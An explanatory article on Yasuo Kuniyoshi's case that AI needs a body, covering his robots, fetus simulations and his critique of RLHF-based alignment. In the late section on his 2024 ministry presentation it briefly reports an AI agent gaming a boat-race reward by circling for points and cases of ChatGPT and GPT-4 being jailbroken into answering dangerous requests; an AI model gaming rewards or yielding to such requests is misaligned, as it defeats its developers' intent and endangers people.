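# Yasuo Kuniyoshi on why artificial intelligence needs a body

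## Who is Yasuo Kuniyoshi, and what does he say AI lacks?

Yasuo Kuniyoshi (國吉康夫) is a Japanese roboticist at the University of Tokyo who studies how intelligence could grow out of a body moving through its surroundings. Since at least 2007, he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) built in other ways handles words without grasping their meaning and fails when something happens that its makers did not expect. In *From Embodiment To Super-Embodiment*, a keynote abstract, Kuniyoshi (2025) calls embodiment "crucial for resolving the reliability and alignment challenges in contemporary AI". Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values.

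He uses "embodiment" to mean the stable constraints that a body and its surroundings place on everything an agent senses and does, not simply having sensors and motors. For example, whatever a person does or learns, their arm bends at the elbow and not halfway along the forearm, and when one hand touches the other, both feel it.

### Career

Kuniyoshi received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 1991. In an interview with Takehiro Mizutani for the university's *In pursuit of artificial intelligence with a human mind* (2017), he said that as a graduate student he wanted to make a robot that could recognise and imitate what people do, and that he read everything from the psychology of vision to philosophy for this purpose. *Teaching by Showing* (Kuniyoshi, Inoue and Inaba, 1991) presented such a system, which watched a person pick things up and put them down, recognised the actions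 as they happened, and generated a sequence of commands for a robot.

Kuniyoshi and Inoue (1993), in *Qualitative Recognition of Ongoing Human Action Sequences*, moved on to people assembling blocks. People don't pause between actions as they work, so the program had to determine where each action began and ended, what sort of action it was, and where in the scene to look. It had to do this fast enough to produce a symbolic description of the task while the person was still working. The paper appeared at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. Kuniyoshi's biography lists an IJCAI Outstanding Paper Award without a year or title, presumably for this paper.

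After his doctorate, he joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a research institute under Japan's trade and industry ministry. He spent 1996–97 as a visiting scholar at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2001 and became a full professor in 2005. Since 2012 he has also directed a joint centre of Toyota and the research institute RIKEN.

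In 2016 he became director of the University of Tokyo's new Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which was set up on 1 October with a ten-year plan running to the end of September 2026. In its press release, *東京大学 次世代知能科学研究センターを設置* (2016), the university said the center's purpose was to get past the framework and limits of the AI of the day. It would focus on intelligence "beyond" deep learning, with interaction and changing information as its basic principles, and on AI that also understands human minds, values and ethics. This is the university's wording and not only his, but the aims are very close to those of his own programme.

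### The problems behind the argument

Most of today's AI uses deep learning. A network made of many layers of simple units takes in numbers that represent a picture or a sentence. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the network's output fits the examples. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a very large network of this kind, trained to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, and often in images and code too.

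Japanese research planners knew the weak points of deep learning well before ChatGPT. The Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), a public think tank, held a workshop on them in January 2020. In its report, *深層学習と知識・記号推論の融合によるAI基盤技術の発展* (2020), CRDS credited deep learning with better-than-human results in image recognition, reading comprehension, Go and poker. It also criticized the method for needing a great deal of data and computing, and said that nobody can tell how it will behave in situations its builders did not have in mind. Kuniyoshi had the same worry about robots more than a decade earlier, when deep learning had hardly begun.

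General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks and situations, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a person. Hiroshi Yamakawa is a Japanese researcher who hopes to build it by learning from the architecture of the whole brain. In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017), he suggested testing for it by whether a system can solve problems its designers did not anticipate.

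The symbol grounding problem is the question of how words, or the symbols inside a machine, become connected to the things they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in 1990 and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every word only with other Chinese words.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first described the frame problem in 1969 as the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. In the wider sense used here, it is the problem of how a system can determine what is relevant to an action. A robot carrying a cup of tea across a room has to take into account that the cup is full but can ignore the colour of the walls. This is hard to program because nobody can list everything that matters for every errand. A robot that checks everything never gets started, and one that checks a fixed list misses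 anything left off it.

Two roboticists had already suggested that the solution to this problem involves the body. Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built insect-like robots that reacted directly to what they sensed, and argued that a robot can use the world itself instead of an internal model of it. Rolf Pfeifer, at the University of Zurich, argued that the shape and materials of a body do part of the work that people usually credit to the brain. Kuniyoshi borrowed several of Pfeifer's slides for his own teaching.

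The technological singularity is a term used more in public debate than in the laboratory. Kumon and Hagi (2016), in *AIをどう見るか* ("How to See AI"), describe it as the predicted arrival in the near future of machines vastly more intelligent than humans. Kaori Ishida, who has written on the merging of humans, robots and AI, counts symbol grounding and the frame problem among five deep difficulties for singularity theory. So the puzzles that occupy Kuniyoshi come up in Japanese arguments about the singularity, whether or not he takes part in them.

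### What he found missing before language models

Kuniyoshi's most direct early statement is a single slide from a December 2007 lecture, *ロボットと知能* ("Robots and Intelligence"), in which he criticises what he calls conventional intelligent robots. A robot that seems to understand speech has a speech recogniser, a speech synthesiser and a dictionary of concepts, with fixed links between them, but he writes that it does not understand "meaning". Its recognition, judgement and action follow rules that people wrote beforehand. When it learns, it only combines ready-made pieces of behaviour to fit a standard that people chose. Such a robot can perform well in a demonstration if everything stays within the range its designers imagined, but its behaviour turns to nonsense when something unforeseen happens. He notes that the usual remedy was to widen the range.

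Kuniyoshi's own early work may be open to the same criticism. The 1993 program sorted its visual input using categories that he and Inoue had drawn from their own analysis of physical actions, which looks a lot like people deciding in advance what the machine can recognise.

The machines on this slide are robots with cameras and motors, but Kuniyoshi still faults them. In his view, they have no way for meaning to arise from what the body does, because their designers put the meaning in by hand. "AI needs a body" is therefore a slightly misleading summary of his position, since adding legs to a conventional program would not solve the problem he describes.

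Kuniyoshi makes the point more theoretically in the same lecture. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to measure the amount of information in a message, roughly by how much uncertainty it removes. Kuniyoshi observes that Shannon defined the amount of information but never defined information itself. An engineer can send a message down a wire without loss and not know what it is about. Kuniyoshi argues that to understand meaning, we have to ask how the information came about and what somebody then does with it. Both answers involve events in the physical world and an agent that takes part in them.

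Two of the slides he took from Pfeifer show what this could look like. One shows the economist Herbert Simon's ant, which follows a crooked path across a beach. The path looks complicated because the beach is, and the ant may be following quite a simple rule. The slide summarizes this as a formula in which goal, environment and body together produce the actual motion.

The other example is an experiment by René te Boekhorst and Marinus Maris with small robots, called "Didabots", in an arena scattered with polystyrene cubes. The robots were programmed only to avoid obstacles. When a sensor on one side detected something, the robot turned the other way. A cube straight ahead fell between the sensors, so the robot pushed it along without detecting it. When the robot detected a second cube at its side, it turned away and left the two cubes together. After a while the cubes were in heaps and the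 robots seemed to have been tidying up, though nobody had programmed them to. The same program would have made no heaps if the sensors had pointed forwards. Pfeifer compared the result to the behaviour of real ants, which pile up their dead.

The Didabots are good evidence that organised behaviour can come from the fit between a body and a place, but much weaker evidence about meaning, since a heap of cubes is not about anything. In his lecture, Kuniyoshi linked bodies to meaning by saying that people can understand one another's actions and words because their concepts have something in common, which ultimately rests on the similarity of their bodies. The idea is plausible, but in 2007 it was still mostly a research programme, and the jumping robots and simulated fetus in the rest of the lecture were first steps in it.

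By 2017 the example had become a self-driving car, shown in a figure in the University of Tokyo feature. The car can take a passenger to the university on a simple instruction. If the passenger starts to feel sick and faint on the way, it does not turn round and drive to a hospital unless somebody has programmed it to. A human driver would see at once that the passenger's condition matters more than the instruction, but the car does not connect that condition with its destination. This is an everyday case of the frame problem. It also involves some symbol grounding, because the car has only the address, without the driver's knowledge of what people want from a car journey.

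The car example comes from a figure caption. In the running text, Mizutani writes, without quoting Kuniyoshi, that AI cannot adapt to unplanned conditions because it does not "think" as humans do, and that it must think in the same way as humans to be truly intelligent and highly adaptable. Kuniyoshi's own statements are milder. He says it is necessary to understand human intelligence and "the basic principles that generate human behavior". He describes his ultimate aim as a robot with "the real ability to understand correctly what people are saying", one that converses naturally by drawing on "its own experiences and bodily sensations". Mizutani very likely got the argument from Kuniyoshi, since it matches the 2007 slide, including the exception for things programmed in advance, but the wording that AI "must" think like humans is Mizutani's.

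Kuniyoshi turned his criticism to deep learning at about this time. He spoke in the University of Tokyo's lecture series *深層学習の先にあるもの* (2018) ("What Lies Beyond Deep Learning"), in which Yamakawa also took part. Kuniyoshi (2018), in *Towards the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence*, discussed ways around the "pitfalls" that hinder deep learning's use in society. Not all of the objections on the 2007 slide apply to deep learning. A deep network finds its own patterns in the data, so the objection that people wrote the rules no longer fits. But people still choose what the network has to get right, and unforeseen situations are still a problem. The objection about meaning also remains, and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *真に人間のためになる次世代AIへ*, made it against GPT in almost the same words.

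### Capability, understanding and reliability

One short summary of this view, "AI without a body cannot be truly intelligent", can mean at least three things. The capability claim is that AI without a body cannot become generally intelligent. The understanding claim is that such AI does not grasp the meaning of what it says, however well it performs. The reliability claim is that it will fail in unpredictable and inhuman ways outside its training data.

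A person can hold any one of these claims about capability, understanding and reliability and reject the others. Someone could think that a bodiless AI will one day do every job a human can do without understanding what it is saying. Someone else could believe that it understands but not trust it to drive. A single generally intelligent system without a body would disprove the capability claim, and tests on unfamiliar cases can assess the reliability claim. No test score alone can settle the understanding claim, because that claim allows for excellent performance without understanding.

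Kuniyoshi makes the claim about understanding outright in his 2007 remark about "meaning", but he is talking about robots whose vocabulary was wired up by hand. He makes most of the reliability claim on the same slide, and the car illustrates it. The "inhuman" part has less support. In 2007 he says only that behaviour becomes nonsense, and the contrast with human thinking comes from Mizutani ten years later. Neither source shows that the missing body causes the failures. Both describe the fault as dependence on what designers foresaw, and Kuniyoshi proposes embodiment as the cure.

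These sources do not contain the capability claim, but one could construct it from two premises. Mizutani writes that truly intelligent AI must think as humans do. He also reports that Kuniyoshi's team concluded from their work on robots that human behaviour comes more from the constraints of body and environment than from regulation by the central nervous system. Together, these premises suggest that such an AI needs a body. But the first is the journalist's, and a critic would challenge it because an AI might reach the same range of abilities in a quite different way. The second is about how people move, and applying it to how they think requires a further argument.

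Yamakawa's test brings the 2007 slide a little closer to the capability claim. If general intelligence means solving problems that the designers did not assume, then a robot that fails outside its designers' assumptions does not have it. But this conclusion covers only the robots of 2007, not what a later system without a body could do.

Searches under both Japanese spellings of his name (國吉康夫 and 国吉康夫) found no forecast from him about the singularity, neither a date nor a prediction that it will never come. They also found no flat statement that general AI is impossible without a body. He does not seem pessimistic about machines in general. He has spent his career trying to build the robot he described to Mizutani, a remarkable piece of AI that would really understand what people say to it.

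## Why does he think a body and a history of development are needed?

In *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour*, Kuniyoshi (2019) says he wants machines to have both autonomy and sociality. Autonomy here means coping with open-ended situations. Sociality means communicating with people about what the machine is doing and about those people's intentions, values and feelings. Machines must be able to do both in circumstances that nobody programmed or trained them for. He argues that this requires a body, but that a body alone is not enough.

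### The trouble with separate modules

Kuniyoshi starts from an engineering complaint, already about thirty years old, about a common way to build robots. Engineers make separate units for recognition, decisions, action and language, and have them pass symbols or numbers to each other. He objects that the same symbol can mean different things to different units, depending on the situation.

He gives no example, but suppose a kitchen robot's vision unit labels anything of a certain shape "cup", and its gripping unit responds to that label with enough force to hold a china mug. That much force would crush a full paper cup. Testing each unit separately wouldn't reveal the fault, because it lies in the label passed between them.

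Brooks's early robots avoided this problem by having no internal symbols. Each unit linked sensors directly to motors, and the units worked in parallel on one shared body. If one unit turns the wheels, the whole robot turns, and that same movement changes every camera view and touch reading, so the changes are consistent with each other. A gripper that loosens when it senses a paper cup giving way does not depend on how the vision unit defines a cup.

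### What a constraint does

Kuniyoshi's own example of embodiment is a swinging arm, which can follow infinitely many paths while the distances between its joints stay the same. Some invented measurements make this more concrete. Take an arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper arm of 30 cm and a forearm of 25 cm. If the shoulder is at (0, 0), the elbow at (x₁, y₁) and the wrist at (x₂, y₂), then every possible posture satisfies two equations:

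x₁² + y₁² = 900

(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² = 625

Four numbers describe the posture and two equations restrict them, leaving only the shoulder and elbow angles free. The wrist is never more than 55 cm from the shoulder. When the elbow makes a right angle, that distance is √1525 cm, or about 39 cm, whichever way the arm points. The equations also limit movement. When the elbow is directly below the shoulder, it can move sideways at any speed, but at that instant it cannot move up or down.

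Kuniyoshi calls such constraints "orthogonal" to the interaction between the system and its surroundings, because they always hold but don't determine any particular action, such as where the arm goes. He contrasts this with the supervised training of image-recognition networks, which fits outputs to individual inputs. The two equations also apply to arm swings missing from any record of past movements, such as one made when somebody trips. He adds that a robot with a body somewhat like ours cannot behave in a "totally bizarre" way, and compares this to how people regularly make sense of what dogs do.

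The argument is convincing for arms but less so for decisions. Bones prevent a wrist from being 70 cm from the shoulder, but they don't prevent someone from driving a sick passenger to the university, a bad decision that involves only possible movements. A network could also learn a good approximation of the two equations from enough examples, though a real arm has the advantage of satisfying them exactly without learning. Bodily constraints could affect judgement too only if judgement grew out of bodily interaction, and Kuniyoshi's account of development is meant to explain how that could happen.

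### Why the account begins before birth

Kuniyoshi accepts that robots without internal representations can behave like insects but probably can't think or communicate. Thought and communication require representations, so the symbol grounding problem comes back. Following other researchers, he suggests that the problem may disappear if a system's representations emerge from its own interactions, as a child's do, instead of coming from a designer.

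Developmental robotics tries to reproduce this growth in machines. By 2019, researchers in the field had built robots that learned to imitate, to share another's focus of attention, to discover what can be done with objects, and to use some words. But if each ability has its own learning model, somebody still has to connect the models, and the problem of the paper cup returns. Kuniyoshi therefore wants one system to acquire one function after another while it is running, from simple movement up to human-like cognition. Each new ability would build on others already connected to the body.

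This is only an argument against joining separately made parts. A single network that learns many tasks together also has no such joins, and nothing in the argument so far shows that it needs a body.

A single system that develops continuously needs a starting point. Kuniyoshi compares development to a mathematical system that unfolds from a fixed rule and a starting state. Nobody knows the rule or the starting state, so he proposes to guess a minimal set of principles, put them in a body, let the system run, compare the result with human development and revise the guess. Small errors can grow large in such a system, so he begins with the womb, where there are fewer outside disturbances. Even so, a small mistake in the model of the fetus might make the simulated child develop very differently from a real one.

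He then offers a hypothesis in three stages:

- **Early in the womb.** Fluid resists every movement, so moving a limb produces a smooth, continuous sensation. Simple learning in the brain can pick up these correlations and form a basic map of the body.
- **Later in the womb.** The fetus has less room and keeps bumping into things. A weak, steady sensation followed by a blunt peak may be a first lesson in prediction and cause. When the fetus touches itself, two places on the skin respond at once, which does not happen when it touches the wall of the womb, and this difference could separate its own body from other objects.
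- **After birth.** Other people touch the baby, and these touches do not match any movement of its own. Kuniyoshi suggests that the failed predictions lead the brain to model somebody else's movements using parts of the system that controls its own. Imitation could follow, and eventually an understanding of what others see, feel and intend.

His simulations of the fetus cover the beginning of development, but most of what he ultimately wants from AI belongs to the stage after birth.

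### Robots with no plan of movement

A system that learns from its own movements needs something to make it move in the first place. Ready-made actions give it too little variety, and purely random signals waste time because there are so many combinations of muscles to try. Kuniyoshi's alternative, which he first reported with Shinsuke Suzuki in 2004, uses a simple formula called a chaotic map:

f(x) = 1 − αx²

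The output becomes the next input, and so on. Kuniyoshi gives the chaotic range of α as about 1.4011 to 2. The numbers then stay within bounds but never settle into a repeating cycle, and tiny differences grow quickly. Here are two runs with α = 2 whose starting values differ by only 0.001:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.300 | 0.820 | −0.345 | 0.762 | −0.162 | 0.948 | −0.796 | −0.266 | 0.858 | −0.474 | 0.551 |
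| Second run | 0.301 | 0.819 | −0.341 | 0.768 | −0.179 | 0.936 | −0.753 | −0.135 | 0.964 | −0.858 | −0.471 |

Each motor in the robots has its own map, which takes input from a sensor in that motor. The basic design does not connect the maps directly, but they affect each other because every motor moves the same body, which changes what all the sensors detect.

A simplified calculation shows how order can arise from this. Suppose two legs hang from one body, so that each leg's sensor picks up 60% of its own map's output and 40% of the other's. If the first readings are 0.3 and −0.5, the maps produce 0.82 and 0.5, and the next readings are 0.692 and 0.628. The following two pairs are 0.110 and 0.144, then 0.969 and 0.966. The readings still change sharply from one round to the next, but the legs now move almost in step. The coupling in a real robot is more complicated than a fixed 60:40 mixture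 because it changes with the robot's posture and what the robot is touching.

Kuniyoshi's best demonstration is a symmetrical robot with 12 legs, each on springs. Each leg has its own map, which takes the leg's angle as input and sets the force on that leg. The robot started with random movements, settled into a regular gait within a few seconds and travelled across the floor. When it hit a wall, the timing between the legs became chaotic. About 2.5 seconds later, a new pattern of coordination appeared and the robot moved off in another direction. It had no program for walking or avoiding walls, no reward and no earlier training. Some versions have a few weak internal links, but these are symmetrical and do not specify a gait.

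This result is striking, though "adaptation" may overstate it. The robot had no goal that the wall was blocking, and since it learned nothing, it would have to go through the same disordered movement at the next wall. Shim and Husbands (2012) pointed out that it was still unclear how to harness chaos so that a robot could find and learn a desired behaviour, and they built a system to do this. Kuniyoshi later credited them with making the approach much more general and effective.

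His roll-and-rise humanoid did have a goal, which was to get up from lying on its back. It swung its legs to build momentum and rocked onto its feet. The University of Tokyo feature explains that his team had studied how people get up and found that their movements vary a lot, except at a narrow "gateway" around the moment when the soles touch the ground. A robot that passes through the gateway correctly can move imprecisely before and after it. The robot's body could therefore produce much of the movement without precise control, but the researchers had found the gateway for it.

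### The simulated fetus

Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues, with Kuniyoshi as senior author, applied the same idea to human development in *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus* (2016). They simulated a fetus at 32 weeks of gestation, with 21 rigid body parts, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch receptors, which were packed more densely where human skin is more sensitive. Each muscle had its own oscillator in a simulated spinal cord instead of a chaotic map, and again the muscles had no direct links between them. The fetus began to move its whole body spontaneously, and its movements resembled those of real fetuses on several statistical measures.

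The spinal cord passed signals on to a simulated cerebral cortex with 2.6 million neurons and 5.3 billion connections (synapses). The researchers based its long-range wiring on brain scans of 15 preterm infants. The cortex learned by slightly strengthening the connection from one neuron to another when the first fired just before the second, and weakening it when the first fired just after. The researchers made the weakening slightly larger than the strengthening (0.0012 against 0.001), so connections between neurons that fired independently gradually weakened.

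They ran the model for 1,000 simulated seconds with the fetus floating in fluid inside an elastic womb, and again with an identical fetus lying on a flat, rigid bed. They then stopped the connections from changing, stimulated different parts of the body and recorded which parts of the cortex responded.

More of the cortex responded specifically to the head, the trunk, an arm or a leg after learning in the womb than after learning on the bed. The difference also appeared in proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. After learning on the bed, 32.0% of the responses to these signals were spread across several body parts, compared with 21.1% after learning in the womb (P = 0.031, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time).

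The researchers traced this to differences in sensation. Fluid presses on the whole surface of a moving arm, so touch signals within the arm rise and fall together. On a hard bed, a leg that pushes down also changes the pressure on the back, which mixes signals from different parts of the body.

In a second test, the team moved both trained cortices into identical newborn bodies lying on a bed, and had the right arm move in view of the eyes. They looked for places in the cortex that responded to sight and bodily sensation together but not to either alone. The cortex trained in the womb had significantly more such places (P < 0.001). In this model at least, a clearer map of the body made it easier to combine bodily sensation with vision later.

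### How far the fetus supports the argument

Both fetuses in the 2016 experiment had the same body, so the experiment compares two environments, not learning with and without a body. It also isn't quite a model of preterm birth. Kuniyoshi calls the bed an extreme version of preterm birth, but his colleague Hoshinori Kanazawa, a co-author of the study, labels the condition in December 2025 lecture slides as a shortened stay in the womb and "≠" preterm birth.

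A more serious problem for his argument is that, as Park, Mori and colleagues (2017) noted in *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics between a physical body*, the simulated cortex had no influence on the body's movements. Kuniyoshi defends this as realistic, because the nerve fibres that run from cortex to spinal cord are still immature at 32 weeks. But it means that the same cortex, with no body attached, would have learned the same things from a recording of the same signals. Someone who believes in learning from data could accept the whole result and conclude that AI needs better data.

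An earlier and simpler fetus, which Kuniyoshi built with Hiroki Mori, is more useful here because its learning did change its movements. Touch signals fed back into the circuits that drove the muscles, and those connections adjusted with experience. Jerky limb movements became more frequent first, then contacts between hand and face, as in human fetuses. When Mori and Kuniyoshi changed the body by spreading the touch receptors evenly over the skin instead of concentrating them on the face, hands and feet, both increases were significantly smaller. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition*, write that the evenly covered fetus developed none of the normal kicking and jerking. Even on Kuniyoshi's more modest description, this is better evidence that the details of a body affect what a system learns to do.

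The 2016 model has other limits. The researchers sorted the touch and position signals by body part and assigned them to strips of cortex in the order leg, trunk, arm, head, so the model refined a map whose outline it already had. This arrangement was the same in both settings, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The model also left out the structures beneath the cortex, and the team ran only five simulations in each setting.

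The fetus mainly learned where its limbs were, which is a long way from learning language or common sense. Kuniyoshi writes that the work fills in "the very beginning part" of the developmental story, and he lists motivation, emotion, internal organs and genes among the things still to be added. The fetus's inability to talk is therefore not a fair objection to the work, but the step from a body map to understanding what people say was still a hypothesis in 2019.

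### The model since 2016

Later work has mostly added detail to the early stages. In *Open-ended movements structure sensorimotor information in early human development* (2022), Kanazawa, Yamada and colleagues filmed real babies, 12 newborns and ten three-month-olds, moving freely for a minute each. They then used a model of the infant body to estimate the activity and sensations of 144 muscles. The signals formed 22 groups that followed the layout of the limbs. The sequence of patterns differed significantly from chance in the older babies (P = 0.021) but not in the newborns. In the University of Tokyo press release, Kanazawa listed the effects on walking, reaching and higher cognition as topics for future study.

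In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) studied why infants reach for something they feel when nobody rewards them for it. In their simulation, an agent first learns through spontaneous movement what its own body normally feels like. When a touch departs from that expectation, the agent reaches towards it. Another experiment, by Kanazawa and others, comes closer to testing the value of a developmental history. A simulated body first sorted its muscles into cooperating groups through spontaneous movement. It could then learn, with rewards, to do something like rolling over, while a version without the groups could not.

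Kanazawa also acknowledges in his slides that embodiment alone cannot explain how infants' movements and sensations become organised. In the study of real babies, he and his colleagues had measured how often one group of signals helped to predict another. Links that were sparse in the newborns tended to be more common in the three-month-olds, while dense links tended to be less common. Kanazawa tentatively reads this as a sign of curiosity, with babies seeking out unfamiliar sensations. Kuniyoshi had already listed motivation as a missing ingredient, so this refines his case more than it reverses it, though it makes the body one of several requirements.

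The group's current model of the infant body, EMFANT, has 162 muscle-tendon units and 5,000 touch sensors. In *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*, López, Kanazawa and colleagues including Kuniyoshi (2026) recorded a six-month-old for just under two minutes and replayed the movements on EMFANT, on the child-sized robot iCub and on another simulated infant, MIMo. The sensations from any two of these bodies correlated at about 0.4, compared with less than 0.2 when the researchers shuffled the order of events. This gives some support to Kuniyoshi's idea that similar bodies provide common ground, although much of the experience differed from body to body. EMFANT was following a recording and had no cortex learning from the sensations.

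Simulations are also starting to include other people, as his account of life after birth requires. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) builds on MIMo and generates what an infant would see and feel during social interaction. In his research plan for 2025 to 2027, *Constructive Approach to the Emergence of Moral Sense*, Kuniyoshi instead proposes to give the simulated baby internal organs.

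## How did his case change after large language models?

Kuniyoshi's argument had clearly shifted by 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and the plan to give the simulated baby organs is part of that shift. He now says less about what machines cannot do and more about whether people can rely on them and whether machines can tell good from bad. Most of these ideas are older than ChatGPT, but language models gave him something new to criticize.

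### His presentation to the education ministry

On 11 June 2024, Kuniyoshi presented 24 slides to a subcommittee on the promotion of basic research (基礎研究振興部会). The subcommittee is part of the Council for Science and Technology, which advises Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT). According to MEXT's list of meetings, *第12期 科学技術・学術審議会 基礎研究振興部会 開催実績* (2025), the first item that day was how to strengthen AI research, with "Physical Intelligence" as the theme.

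He began with GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. He repeated that it does not really understand "meaning", and criticised developers' use of training on human feedback to stop it from giving unsuitable answers. He describes this as shallow control of the output that fails unpredictably outside the range of the training data, leaving the system to behave in ways alien to people. His examples were published cases from 2023 in which people got ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer dangerous requests that the models normally refuse.

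He added some older failures of machine learning. In one, researchers altered pictures so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network no longer recognised what was in them. In another, an AI that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race.

The same slide includes Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Kuniyoshi asks what "harm" is. A robot cannot apply the law unless it can recognise harm and work out which consequences of an action matter. These are the symbol grounding problem and the frame problem, so for him alignment largely consists of difficulties he had been describing since 2007.

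### Training on human feedback

The full name of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already continue a text. People look at two of its answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is:

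P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model moves too far from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the language model can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

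In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, not the reasons behind them. A model that refuses a request because it has worked out that somebody could get hurt gets the same score as one that refuses because the request resembles others it lost points for answering. The two may behave very differently when the same request comes in an unfamiliar form, which is the best argument for calling the method shallow.

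"Output control" is a slightly misleading description because it suggests a filter on a finished model. RLHF changes the model's own weights and may change how it processes a request. Researchers have to find out by experiment how deep those changes go. The failed safeguards also support only part of his criticism. They are good evidence that the models were unreliable, but much weaker evidence that they lacked understanding, because a model that fails to refuse a dangerous question and gives a usable answer has followed the question well enough.

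Like Kuniyoshi, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) criticizes the method, calling it "very misleading" and arguing that it cannot produce truly moral AI. It traces morality to the care that mammals give their young, and proposes giving AI self-awareness, empathy and the ability to work out what others are thinking. Kuniyoshi would ask what kind of body these mental abilities developed from.

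### A body as more than an interface

The ministry had a more practical interest in bodies. Its paper for the meeting, *フィジカル・インテリジェンス研究（仮称）について* (2024), describes robots as a way to bring AI from the digital world into the physical one and save labour. In *フィジカルAIシステムに関する基礎研究課題* (2024), Tsuyoshi Motegi of the think tank CRDS listed problems with current AI for the subcommittee, including efficiency, logic, safety and reliability. Embodiment was also on the list, but as an explanation of "operating in the real world". Motegi expected AI with physical abilities to spread from desk work to work on site.

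Kuniyoshi told the same meeting that embodiment is not merely a physical interface between AI and the world. One of his examples was the passive dynamic walker, a machine with swinging legs that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer. The shape and weight of its parts produce the walking, so there is no controller for the body to connect to the world.

He then made the much larger claim that embodiment could guarantee that an AI keeps to certain standards even in situations it has never learned about. He wrote that it could also be a basis for empathy and mutual understanding with people who have the same kind of body. "Guarantee" is a strong word, since a skeleton restricts movements, not decisions. To explain how a body could restrict decisions too, Kuniyoshi has to include more in it than bones and muscles.

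### Super-embodiment

Kuniyoshi calls the larger idea "super-embodiment". He introduced the term in the title of a February 2024 paper in the *International Journal of Humanoid Robotics*. He used almost the same title for a keynote lecture at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference on 13 August 2025, but changed the end of the subtitle from "Intelligence/Mind" to "Intelligence/Moral".

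In the keynote abstract, Kuniyoshi argues that embodiment must include internal organs, metabolism, mental processes and interactions between agents, as well as mechanical properties and the structure of sensory information. He writes that this super-embodiment can address "sensibilities, values, and morals", and so align AI with people. He calls the goal "artificial humanity".

Organs fit his idea of a constraint quite well. A person who runs upstairs gets out of breath whether late for a meeting or escaping a fire. Lungs affect everything a person does without determining where the person goes, and their effects are much the same from one person to another. The sick passenger in the self-driving car is a good test of the idea. A driver who has felt sick knows from their own body why the passenger needs help.

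Adding mental processes is more awkward, because embodiment was supposed to shape thinking from outside, through a body and its surroundings. If regular mental processes also count as embodiment, it is harder to explain why the regular processes inside a language model do not. The abstract gives no way to distinguish the two.

The 2024 slides do offer a way to treat brain, organs and surroundings together, which is to regard them all as one large system whose parts continually change each other. The example is an artificial octopus arm made of silicone. A motor at the base moves the arm in a tank of water, and sensors along it measure how much it bends. A computer multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results:

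output = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Training adjusts only the weights. The arm keeps wobbling after each push, so its shape at any moment depends on several recent pushes. This gives the system a short memory, and the arm does work that a programmer would otherwise give to a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own earlier activity back into itself. Engineers call this method physical reservoir computing.

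Kuniyoshi summarises the idea as a chain of approximate equalities that runs from the dynamics of body and environment to a complex nonlinear system, then to a recurrent neural network, and finally to the brain. The octopus arm makes the first part of this chain believable. But if a body is roughly equivalent to a neural network, a neural network might also be able to stand in for a body. Kuniyoshi can accept this up to a point, since his fetus model is itself a simulation, but it makes the physical robot less important than he implies in his slogans about the real world.

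### From organs to good and bad

The proposed route to morality starts with interoception, the brain's sense of what is going on inside the body. Kuniyoshi had already written in his 2019 paper that a system of values is based on emotion, which depends on interoception and on the autonomic nerves that control the organs. This route presumably appeals to him because the values do not have to come from a designer. Suffocating, for example, is bad for an animal that needs air, whether or not anyone has labelled it as bad.

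Other roboticists had tried something similar. The WAMOEBA project built robots whose "emotions" depended on battery level and heat, and work on "internal robotics" simulated hunger, thirst, pain and illness. Kuniyoshi objected that neither explained continuous development in a detailed human body. He wanted to start with a fetus that had organs, and expected this to be "an extremely challenging and cumbersome endeavour".

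His group published part of such a system in 2023. The model connects the lungs and circulation to the brainstem and the cerebral cortex. It includes the two branches of the autonomic nervous system and the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline, a chemical that affects alertness. The model's outputs include lung volume and the time between heartbeats. In the 2024 presentation, Kuniyoshi connects the model with "gut feeling" and with *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio's 1994 book on emotion's role in reasoning. He then asks whether the whole system, from organs through interoception and emotion to cognition, might be the foundation for judging good and bad, though the 2023 model does not yet include moral judgment.

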